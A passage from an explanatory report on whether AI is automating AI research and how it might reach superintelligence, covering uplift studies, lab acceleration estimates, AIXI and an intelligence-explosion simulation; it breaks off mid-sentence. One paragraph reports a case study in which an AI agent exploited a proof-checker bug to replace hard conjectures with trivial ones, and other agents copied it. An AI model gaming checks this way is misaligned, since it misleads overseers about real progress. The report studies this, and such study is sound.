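Two papers are a small sample. The examiners also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. To check whether the harness had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, and saw nearly all of them again. They had not yet tested Fable 5 or anything later.

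Other researchers have sent AI-written papers to anonymous reviewers. One of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold for a 2025 workshop. Such a score is limited evidence of quality because reviewers often disagree. When the conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that a second review would reject about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

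### Choosing directions and judging results

In both tests, poor judgement limited the AI systems more than a shortage of ideas did. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks and sometimes outperformed human experts. Such predictions are useful for deciding what to test first, but the AI was given both the ideas and the measure of success.

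AI companies give different accounts of how much people still direct their research. In June, Anthropic said that people made only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions in its research, according to The Decoder. OpenAI said in September that people still set its priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Both statements could be true, because a percentage counts all decisions equally, and choosing which large model to train next can matter more than hundreds of choices about individual experiments. The *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute gives a description closer to OpenAI's, in which AI proposes and tests its own ideas in some projects while people set the priorities and judge the results.

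OpenAI aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including ones that would take an experienced person several days. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had met this goal.

By that definition, the claim is plausible. Kirgis and colleagues found that an earlier model could do days of research engineering without help. Their agents were bad at deciding what would count as an answer and when to start again, but the words "well-defined" and "under human direction" exclude those decisions. OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, requires much more of that kind of judgment.

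### Why more code does not mean equally faster progress

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 50 go on writing code and 50 on everything else. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, it takes 5 days and the project takes 55. The whole project is then 100 ÷ 55 = 1.8 times as fast. In general,

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share not sped up + share sped up ÷ its speed-up)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share goes 10 times as fast | Overall speed-up if it takes no time at all |
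|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

In the first row, even instant coding would only double the overall speed, so making coding more than ten times faster adds little. Extending AI to more of the work helps much more.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that if each project still needs the same amount of other work, faster coding can raise code output only up to a limit. If coding took half of everyone's time and now takes none, people can do twice as many projects, which need twice as much code. A company whose code output has risen fivefold must therefore be using much of that code for something else, perhaps to try ideas that were not worth the effort before. One comment on Kwa's post describes a team that now tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

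The formula assumes that researchers keep working in the same way, so it sometimes underestimates the speedup from AI. If code takes almost no time to write, researchers may write better tools for analysing results or build a quick simulation instead of waiting for a large experiment, which would speed up part of the other half of their work too.

### What controlled studies found

The best way to measure the effect of AI on research would be to decide at random whether people can use it. METR did this for each task that a group of experienced open-source programmers listed from their own projects. Between February and June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers knew their projects very well, so AI may have had less to contribute.

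METR began a larger study in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first study took 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The newcomers took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The study therefore missed many of the tasks AI helps with most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long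 each task had taken.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids part of this problem by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned each participant Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the Opus group reached in eight, so it worked 1.8 times as fast. That is a large gain from one model to another, but it comes from a task with a clear goal that a computer could measure, and it doesn't show how much either model adds to a person working alone.

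These studies matter partly because people judge their own productivity poorly. According to a LessWrong post by the user wunan, one Anthropic system card, a document on a new model's abilities and risks, gave a median self-reported speed-up of 2 times among heavy users and a mean of more than 3. By November 2026, Anthropic staff were informally reporting about 12 times. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, because of the small sample, the wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

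### Is AI already speeding up the laboratories?

The companies' system cards differ, partly because they measure different things. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page card does not mention Sol's part in training Luna. Anthropic's recent cards estimate how much faster its models are improving. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites estimates of at least 1.5 times from the Claude Opus 5.5 card and about 1.7 times from a later card for a Haiku model.

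METR investigated Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on benchmarks, computation, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

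The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions include the reasons for thinking that AI caused the acceleration, so outsiders can examine the trend but not its explanation.

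Anthropic was more cautious in public, writing in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private version. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a warning threshold if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

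If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers' own work by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. The argument has three steps:

- Progress comes from more computation as well as better algorithms. On the yearly figures of Genewein and colleagues, computation grows 3.75 times and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so effective compute grows 11.25 times. Twice that pace would mean growth of 11.25 squared, or about 127 times. If computation still grows 3.75 times, algorithms have to contribute a factor of 34 instead of 3, which means improving about 3.2 times as fast. Cotra's own assumptions give 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration is uncertain.
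- If experiments count as much as labour in finding better algorithms, and AI adds only labour, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times.
- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the necessary speed-up keeps rising. Cotra's rough figure for today is 10 times.

A speed-up of 10 times here means that every researcher does ten days' work in one day, which is much more than a company would gain from hiring ten times as many people. Cotra notes that the figure fits the 12 times that Anthropic staff report, but agreement between a rough model and informal self-reports is weak support. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the first two steps, with Genewein and colleagues' numbers, give a labour speed-up of about 3.5 times.

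AI could double the pace of a leading laboratory and still fail the tests set by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues. People may choose the directions while AI does most of the work that follows. Anthropic also has internal models that are stronger than those tested. And much of the work at a leading laboratory may consist of improving results on known measures step by step, which AI does well, though Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research. METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, so it could be right even if progress on vaguer ones has hardly accelerated.

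### Indicators of automation

Chan and colleagues propose 14 indicators of how far companies have automated AI research and whether people can still oversee it.

| Type of evidence | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; how people, AI and mixed teams compare on them; how often a company's safeguards catch an AI told to sabotage research; how AI misbehaves in tests; how much less computation a fixed score needs each year |
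| Surveys | Staff's use of AI and their estimates of its benefits; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Records of daily work | How researchers divide their time; how much AI-produced work has defects; real attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Company data | The number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how computation is divided among activities; computation as a share of research spending; which actions AI may take without approval |

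No single indicator is enough. Spending on computation may rise because AI is replacing researchers, for example, or because a company is training larger models. Records of researchers' time would be especially useful because they would show what share of the work AI has not yet sped up, which is the number missing from the bottleneck calculation. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting these records with time-tracking software, which raises privacy problems. For commercially sensitive figures, they recommend confidential reports to governments, possibly combined across the industry.

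METR (2026) warns that reports of AI's contributions to research favour successes, and that capability measures lag because they show an acceleration only after it has produced a better model. Company records of time and computation could show the acceleration earlier.

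## What routes lead beyond human level, and what could block them?

AI could become superintelligent without ever taking over the research that improves it. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: scaling up, new algorithms, large collectives of AI systems, and recursive improvement. Only recursive improvement needs AI to do the research. Several routes can advance at once, and gains on one can help another. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) finds that the literature converges on the same four routes, though one of the three works it cites for this is Genewein and colleagues' paper.

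### The four routes

Scaling up means training larger models on more data with more computation. Performance has often improved along a smooth curve as developers added computation, and no other route has a long enough record for forecasters to extrapolate. But the curve doesn't show which new abilities will appear, and computation achieves little if a program uses it for blind search. Strong chess engines examine only a tiny share of the possible continuations, and they play well because they skip the unpromising ones. Such shortcuts can later limit a program, since it won't find a kind of move it never considers, however long it runs. Today's models also improve when they reason for longer, but Genewein and colleagues note that the gains level off fairly quickly.

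New algorithms could remove limits of this kind. Developers currently freeze a model's weights after training, so the model doesn't learn permanently from its work. Many researchers are trying to add lasting learning, longer memory and more reliable planning to the existing design. A more radical change would replace the design itself, for example with chips that work more like neurons, or with training that relies on trial and error from the start. Nobody can forecast such a change. A new method may also show its value only at a large scale, and someone would have to fund that test and run it on chips and software designed for the old method.

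A collective consists of many AI systems that divide up a problem, as the staff of a company do. One system could direct the others, or they could trade services in a market. Large companies need layers of managers because a human chief executive cannot talk to every employee, but an AI chief executive could.

Recursive improvement can take three forms, which Genewein and colleagues compare with the ways humans became more capable:

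- **Code, which corresponds to genes.** AI designs better algorithms or chips for its successors.
- **Data, which corresponds to culture.** AI produces proofs, tools and notes that later systems can use or train on. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go in this way. It searched for good moves, trained on the results and then searched better, while its design stayed the same.
- **Specialisation, which corresponds to cooperation.** Dividing the work frees resources, which the group can spend on more members or further specialisation. Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had had to farm for his food, even with every physics book available.

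Human genes change slowly, so culture and cooperation account for most of the recent growth in human ability. AI systems can change their own code quickly, so self-modification may account for more of their growth.

### What digital systems can do that brains cannot

The owner of an AI system has its complete code and can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned. This matters for research because fields such as chip design need many more researchers as they mature, and training people takes years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a company with AI systems capable of doing research could run about 20 times as many copies of them within hours by taking chips from other work.

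Copies can also share experience. People have to put what they learn into words, which others then have to interpret. Identical AI systems can pool complete records of what each saw and did, or even the adjustments that learning would make to their weights. If 10,000 copies each worked for a day and pooled the results, the next version could draw on 27 years of experience. But the records aren't always enough. If a driver brakes for something outside the camera's view, a system that learns from the video may draw the wrong lesson about when to brake.

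Two other advantages are speed and working memory. A faster computer can speed up a system's reasoning, and current models can take in several books in seconds. All these advantages grow as computers improve, while the human brain stays much the same.

Brains may have advantages too, such as using less energy. Neil Lawrence, whom Genewein and colleagues cite, argues that slow communication is useful because it forces people to form simple, general ideas about the world and each other. A machine without that limit may never need to form such ideas.

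### Would a million copies be a superintelligence?

Even if individual systems stop improving at human level, companies might still be able to run more and faster copies each year. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of copies, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to superintelligence. A system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person can do a century of thinking in a year, with each idea building on the last. Extra copies, by contrast, help only if they can divide the work or if their attempts differ.

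If one copy of a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem and the copies' attempts are independent, 100 copies have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 copies are almost certain to have one. But if all the copies fail because of the same blind spot, adding more doesn't help. Real copies would fall somewhere between these two cases, and it is an open question how much a group of similar models gains from different instructions or specialised training.

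Someone also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, which a computer can do for a formal proof but not for a business strategy. Large groups of systems need coordination (a million copies form about 500 billion pairs), and a persuasive mistake can spread from one system to the next.

The quality of each copy matters too. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outperform large organisations of experts, and copies of a system that only matches the median human start far below that standard. A million copies would probably be superhuman at work that is easy to divide and check, such as searching software for security flaws. It is much less clear that they would be superhuman at choosing a research direction, where poor judgement has so far held AI agents back. Superintelligence has to cover virtually all tasks, so more copies alone may not be enough.

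### Shortages of data, money and chips

Developers may run out of human writing to train on. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and expected developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI, the study's publisher, gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. Training has changed since this forecast. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training, which often use artificial tasks and reinforcement learning, have begun to overtake pre-training on general text as the largest use of computation.

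AI can also produce training data. If a model trains repeatedly on its own unfiltered output, its performance can stall or get worse. Training can work better if the model uses extra computation on each answer and developers keep only the good ones, much as AlphaZero learned from its own searches. Simulations can supply more data where they are accurate enough.

A data shortage would mainly slow scaling. It would also slow recursive improvement that relies on AI-generated data, but it would hardly affect collectives, because running another copy of a trained model needs no new training data. New algorithms that learn more from each example could reduce the problem.

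Money is a firmer limit. If spending on AI hardware kept growing 2.5 times a year, a company that spends $1 billion this year would spend about $9.5 trillion in ten years, so growth has to slow well before then unless AI brings in enormous income. Energy, factories and raw materials also have to keep up. Chips in a large system can also spend more time moving data than calculating, and each additional chip then contributes less.

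These shortages would slow scaling and collectives most, since both need more hardware. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if spending stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would still cut the computing cost of a job by three quarters each year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 after six years. A lack of money could therefore stop the largest models from growing while collectives of existing models became much cheaper to run. Recursive improvement in software needs fewer new chips, although its experiments still use computation.

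### Physical experiments

An AI system might propose a new battery material in seconds, but someone still has to make and test it. Faster computing doesn't speed up chemical reactions or living cells, and no computer can simulate weather, organisms or economies precisely over long periods. More copies of the system can run more experiments at once if there are enough laboratories, but they can't shorten a five-year trial to one year.

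This would slow any route to the extent that superintelligence requires new knowledge of the physical world. It would slow recursive improvement in hardware the most. Software could improve much faster, so a system might become superhuman at mathematics and programming long before it does at medicine.

### Forming new concepts

Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, doubts that computation alone can discover basic new concepts. Today's models learn mainly from text in which people have already described the world using concepts such as force and cause. On this view, which Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier, AI may combine human concepts extremely well but be unable to form new ones from raw observations.

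They illustrate it with a model trained on as much text as today's models, but text that includes only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity. That seems right, but no person alive then could have done it either, because physicists needed more than two centuries of new mathematics, instruments and measurements. The example is therefore good evidence that science needs observation, but weaker evidence that machines cannot form concepts.

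*Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* (2025) describes a similar "abstraction gap". It says physicists reason with conservation laws and symmetries, while language models still operate on surface statistics. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make this description hard to accept for the best current systems, but they do not settle the matter. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes creativity that combines familiar ideas or explores an existing set of rules from creativity that produces a new way of thinking. Genewein and colleagues place the automated proof of new theorems mostly in the first group, along with AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016.

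If the barrier is real, scaling would level off, and recursive improvement could go no faster than experimental science. Genewein and colleagues suggest that collectives could still get far beyond human level. But human groups develop new concepts because some members can, and it isn't obvious how a group would if none of its members could. Such a group might be superhuman only in how quickly it applied existing ideas. A new approach to training, in which systems learn by acting in the world, would address the problem more directly.

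### Tasks without checkable answers

To improve a system, developers or the system itself must be able to tell whether a change made it better. This is easy in chess, where two versions can play each other. It is much harder for general intelligence, especially once a system is better than the people judging it. An automatic test can replace human judges, but a system strongly optimized to score well may exploit a flaw in the test.

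Genewein and colleagues describe a case study by Paglieri and colleagues that shows how this can happen. AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. When they got stuck, one agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The method spread quickly. Other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. A score based on accepted proofs would have shown progress that was not real.

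Recursive improvement is the most vulnerable to this problem, because an error in judging one generation can affect every later one. The problem also limits reinforcement learning, which now accounts for a large part of scaling, and collectives, which need to choose among their members' answers. Developers could use open-ended goals such as scientific progress, where success is harder to fake, but results would arrive slowly and depend partly on luck. Agents that report cheating could help if they had the means to act on it.

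### Regulation and public opposition

Governments could deliberately slow all four routes. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan would slow research, require more openness from AI companies and spread power across more companies and countries. The project's researchers believe that people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it.

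Some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, apply stricter rules to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. A cap on training computation would slow scaling, but it would not stop a company from finding more efficient algorithms or running more copies of a model it already has. Slowing recursive improvement would require rules about how companies use AI in their own research.

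Competition works against any such limit. If a country restricts development, the work may move elsewhere, and governments fear falling behind their military rivals. Genewein and colleagues think coordinated international rules would be hard to achieve and perhaps unrealistic, but they add that a large, visible accident could change what voters and governments will accept.

### AIXI and the theoretical ceiling

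AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, shows what perfect reasoning could and could not achieve. Marcus Hutter, who also helped write *From AGI to ASI*, defined it. In outline, it works as follows:

1. AIXI starts with every computer program that might be producing its observations and rewards. As in Legg and Hutter's formula, each extra bit of length halves a program's weight.
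2. After each observation, it lowers the weight of programs that predicted the observation poorly and drops those that ruled it out.
3. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over the remaining programs according to their weights.

Suppose that AIXI can pull one of two levers each turn. Lever A always gives half a point. AIXI has never tried lever B, and only two programs fit what it has seen. In the shorter program, B never gives any points, and in the other, which is one bit longer, B always gives one point. AIXI therefore assigns the shorter program a probability of 2/3 and the longer one 1/3.

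With one turn left, AIXI pulls A, because B has an expected value of only a third of a point. With ten turns left, pulling A every time would earn 5 points. If AIXI tries B first, it has a 1/3 chance of earning 10 points and a 2/3 chance of earning nothing on that turn and 4.5 points from A afterwards. The expected total is

1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × 4.5 = 6.33 points,

so AIXI tries B, even though it will probably end up half a point worse off.

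Even a perfect reasoner has to experiment when two programs fit all the evidence, because thought alone can't show which is correct. AIXI gets the highest reward on average across all environments, but an agent that always pulls A would beat it in any environment where B never gives a reward. A perfect reasoner also can't predict everything. On average, it can't guess more than half the tosses of a fair coin correctly, and small errors in measuring today's weather become large errors in a long-range forecast.

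No computer can run AIXI, because some of the programs never stop and nobody can identify them all in advance. Researchers can approximate AIXI by limiting the programs' length and running time, but the number of programs roughly doubles with each extra bit. There are about 2.5 million trillion trillion programs of up to 100 bits, the length of about 12 letters of text. Simple approximations therefore need vastly more computation for each small improvement. AIXI also considers only environments that a computer could simulate, which rules out any environment containing AIXI itself. Meulemans and colleagues proposed an extension in 2025 that deals with this.

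Physics also sets limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase information, but these are a poor guide to what a superintelligence could do in practice. For example, a computer will probably never play provably perfect chess, because there are too many possible games, but ordinary chess programs beat every human. Genewein and colleagues see some theoretical support for current methods, since training a large network to predict highly varied data moves it closer to the ideal predictor inside AIXI. They consider these arguments incomplete and inconclusive.

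### Is AI a normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor think the most important limits lie outside AI systems. In an April 2025 essay, they placed AI among general-purpose technologies such as electricity, the car and the internet, as Thompson (2026) recounts in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they expect its effects to be slow "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". Companies have to turn new capabilities into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. They argue that recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design cannot remove these obstacles.

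Narayanan and Kapoor's main example compares AlphaZero with self-driving cars. Both improve through a loop in which better performance produces better data. AlphaZero needed only hours because it could play against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand road testing in each round. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy may require experiments on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies should not let AI developers expand such experiments quickly.

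AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months, sometimes with only 10 or 20 hours of practice. On this view, self-driving cars took so long because AI learned inefficiently from data, and better AI could learn more efficiently. This is a good objection, though it understates how much a teenager already knows after 16 years of moving around and watching traffic. It also doesn't apply to clinical trials, which take time because researchers must wait to see what happens to the patients.

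Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can far surpass people at many real-world tasks. They predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained teams with simple software at forecasting events such as elections, because much of the remaining error comes from chance. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They count the tools people use as part of human ability, so they compare AI on its own with people using AI, who become more capable as AI improves.

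The AI Futures Project agrees that some error is unavoidable but sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. Forecasting has improved repeatedly. Research that the political scientist Philip Tetlock began in the 1980s identified a small group of people who forecast better than the previous best, and methods for combining many forecasts later did better still. These gains make a ceiling at today's level unlikely, but they don't show how much further forecasting can improve. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting may be closer to its limit than most fields.

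The two sides also disagree about how quickly people adopt AI, partly because they count different things. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. For superintelligence, adoption by doctors matters less than adoption by AI companies, which can immediately use a new model in their own research.

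The case for AI as a normal technology is therefore stronger on how slowly AI will change society than on how capable it can become. If hospitals and courts are slow to adopt AI, a company can still improve its models at mathematics or programming, but it might be unable to develop abilities that AI can learn only through use in the real world.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published by Asterisk, sets out where Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology agrees with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very quickly. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor say they believe "strong AGI" will need a feedback loop with the real world and cannot come from a laboratory alone. They accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. In a footnote to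 *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

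## How large a gain in capability is plausible?

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate how fast AI would progress once it did all the work of AI research. They think there is about a 60% chance that better software alone would produce, within one year, at least three years' worth of AI progress at the recent pace, and about a 20% chance that it would produce at least ten years' worth. Converting years of progress into a gain in ability requires a unit of ability, which public claims about superintelligence often lack.

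### What "ten times more capable" could mean

Imagine an AI system that does the work of one good software engineer. Its developers could call any of the following a tenfold improvement:

- The system works ten times as fast, so it finishes ten weeks' work in one week, unless it has to wait for something else.
- The company runs ten copies, which can complete ten separate projects at once but may not finish a single project any sooner.
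- The company trains a successor with ten times the effective compute, which makes it better by an amount that nobody can calculate in advance.
- The system rises from the level of the world's 100th best engineer to that of the 10th best.

Even for a single skill, the size of a gain depends on the scale used to measure it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord uses the example of chess, where steady growth in Elo ratings means exponential growth in the odds of winning. If a program starts level with an opponent rated 2,800 and gains 100 points a year for eight years, its rating rises by 29%, to 3,600. Its chance of winning, ignoring draws, almost doubles, from 50% to 99%, and its odds of winning rise a hundredfold, from 1:1 to 100:1.

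Some measures, such as METR's time horizon, can become infinite while the system remains limited. Another of Ord's examples is the average time between failures. A system that fails once in 10 tasks succeeds 90% of the time, and one that fails once in 1,000 succeeds 99.9% of the time. If it stops failing, the time between failures is infinite, but the success rate is only 100%. Ord thinks effective compute could behave similarly. Unlimited effective compute would solve many problems, but AI might still do poorly in fields where no program can score the answers.

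### Masayoshi Son's "10,000 times"

In June 2024, SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, told shareholders that artificial superintelligence would exceed human capabilities by a factor of 10,000, according to Reuters' *SoftBank CEO talks up artificial super intelligence ambitions* (2024). Robson's *AI 10,000-times smarter than humans will be here in a decade* (2024) reported that he expected this within a decade, and AGI, which he thought would be about ten times smarter than humans, within three to five years. The figure appeared again a year later in Free Malaysia Today's *SoftBank aims to become top ‘artificial super intelligence’ platform provider* (2025).

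Reuters wrote of human "capabilities", while the headline of *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth to create artificial* (Daniel, 2024) uses the phrase "smarter than a human". Neither is a unit of measurement, and the claim's meaning changes completely depending on which unit the reader chooses.

| Unit | What 10,000 times would mean |
|---|---|
| Speed | A year of human thinking takes 53 minutes |
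| Copies | 10,000 workers of human ability, as many as a large company employs |
| Effective compute | Four years of growth at ten times a year |
| Strength at chess | A lead of 1,600 Elo points |
| Rank in a profession | The distance from the 10,000th best person to the best |

The last of these gaps already exists between people. A company with enough chips could produce the gap in copies as soon as it had one system of human ability. A system that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person would be far more extraordinary. Son's number, as reported, is therefore too vague to be right or wrong. In *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*, a June 2026 message to investors, Son wrote only that superintelligence would "far surpass human intelligence", without giving a multiple. SoftBank owns shares in OpenAI, so he has a financial interest in high expectations.

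### Three thresholds for superintelligence

Chalmers's threshold is as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. It is the most demanding threshold in spirit and also the hardest to apply, since scales of human skill in fields such as physics or programming don't extend to mice and so can't measure that distance.

Genewein and colleagues count a system as a superintelligence only if it can reliably outperform an organisation of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years. The system must do this on virtually all tasks, in perhaps a tenth of the time. With 20,000 experts, it would have to outdo 200,000 expert-years of work in one year. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, so they cannot build a superintelligence first. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter test, under which a system is superintelligent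 if adding a large group of people to it would make virtually no difference to its performance. They decided against it, partly because people would still have to decide which results were worth having.

The forecasters at AI Futures define a superintelligent AI researcher as one that is better than the best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median professional at a leading AI company. Davidson and Houlden assume that this median professional is about the 1,000th best in the world, so going from the median to the best is a 1,000-fold improvement in rank. Two more jumps of that size give a million-fold improvement, which would make the system about as good as the best researcher one could expect to find on a million Earths. AI Futures' full superintelligence would be superhuman in every cognitive field.

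A very large number of copies of an expert-level AI might meet Genewein and colleagues' threshold if they coordinated well, but no number of copies would meet AI Futures' threshold unless each copy became more skilled.

### The trend in effective compute

Effective compute has the most usable record of growth. Genewein and colleagues use yearly growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms. In orders of magnitude, these are 0.18, 0.40 and 0.48, so algorithms account for a little under half the growth. The hardware and spending factors multiply to 3.75, which is consistent with the roughly fourfold yearly growth in the computation used for the largest training runs.

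Other researchers use higher rates. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt assumes a factor of about 15 a year. Davidson and Houlden's simulation uses four doublings a year, a factor of 16. The newer estimate for algorithms gives a factor of 22.5.

| Growth per year | Doublings per year | Time to grow a million-fold | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
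| 10 times | 3.3 | 6 years | 10 billion times |
| 11.25 times | 3.5 | 5.7 years | 32 billion times |
| 16 times | 4 | 5 years | 1.1 trillion times |
| 22.5 times | 4.5 | 4.4 years | 33 trillion times |

After ten years, the gains from the highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of more than 3,000, but the two rates produce a million-fold gain within 20 months of each other. Years of progress are therefore a steadier measure than multiples of compute, provided everyone uses the same rate. The table assumes that spending keeps growing.

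### A simulation of fully automated research

Davidson and Houlden start their simulation when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. From then on the company gets no more chips, but better software lets the same chips do more research, which produces better software. The company never pauses to let people understand the results or check that the new systems are safe.

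| Input | Range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster software progress is at the start | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the limit of software efficiency | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | 11 |
| Effect of extra parallel labour, p | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

The initial speed-up is much smaller than 900 times because researchers also need computation for experiments, and because copies duplicate each other's work. In a simple economic model, 30 times as many researchers make software progress 30^0.3 = 2.8 times as fast, and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies this by 30^0.5 = 5.5, for a total of about 15 times. Surveys of AI researchers imply speed-ups of 10 to 28 times, though one survey had only five respondents. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central estimate of 8 because weaker AI systems will already have found many of the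 easy improvements.

For r, they start from the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. They raise it to about 4 to account for gains in ability and gains from post-training, then lower it to 1.2, mainly because the supply of chips is fixed and returns probably worsen over time. Because the final value is so close to the starting one, it is easy to miss how much judgement went into it.

The distance to the limit is the most speculative input. A person's brain performs roughly 10^24 operations in 30 years of learning. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10^28, which leaves a gap of four orders of magnitude. They widen this to between two and six because both figures are uncertain. They then add four to ten more because they think human learning is itself far from optimal. People do not live long enough to see much data, only a small part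 of what they learn is relevant to their work, and the material could be much better. They acknowledge that such gains would far exceed anything on record. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2 rose by two orders of magnitude in three years, but found no examples of much larger gains.

The program then repeats four steps:

1. Double the software and add the time this took to the clock.
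2. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(p × (1/r − 1)). This makes the next doubling faster if r is above 1 and slower if it is below 1.
3. Lower r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at the limit.
4. Start again with the new values.

To get probabilities, Davidson and Houlden run the program many times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges.

### One run with the middle values

"Doubling the software" here means any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months. With a speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes three-eighths of a month, or 11.4 days. Since r is 1.2, the next takes 2^(0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1)) = 0.966 times as long, or 11 days.

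If the limit is 11 years of AI progress away, and each of those years is worth eight software doublings, r falls by about 0.014 at every step. The run then goes as follows:

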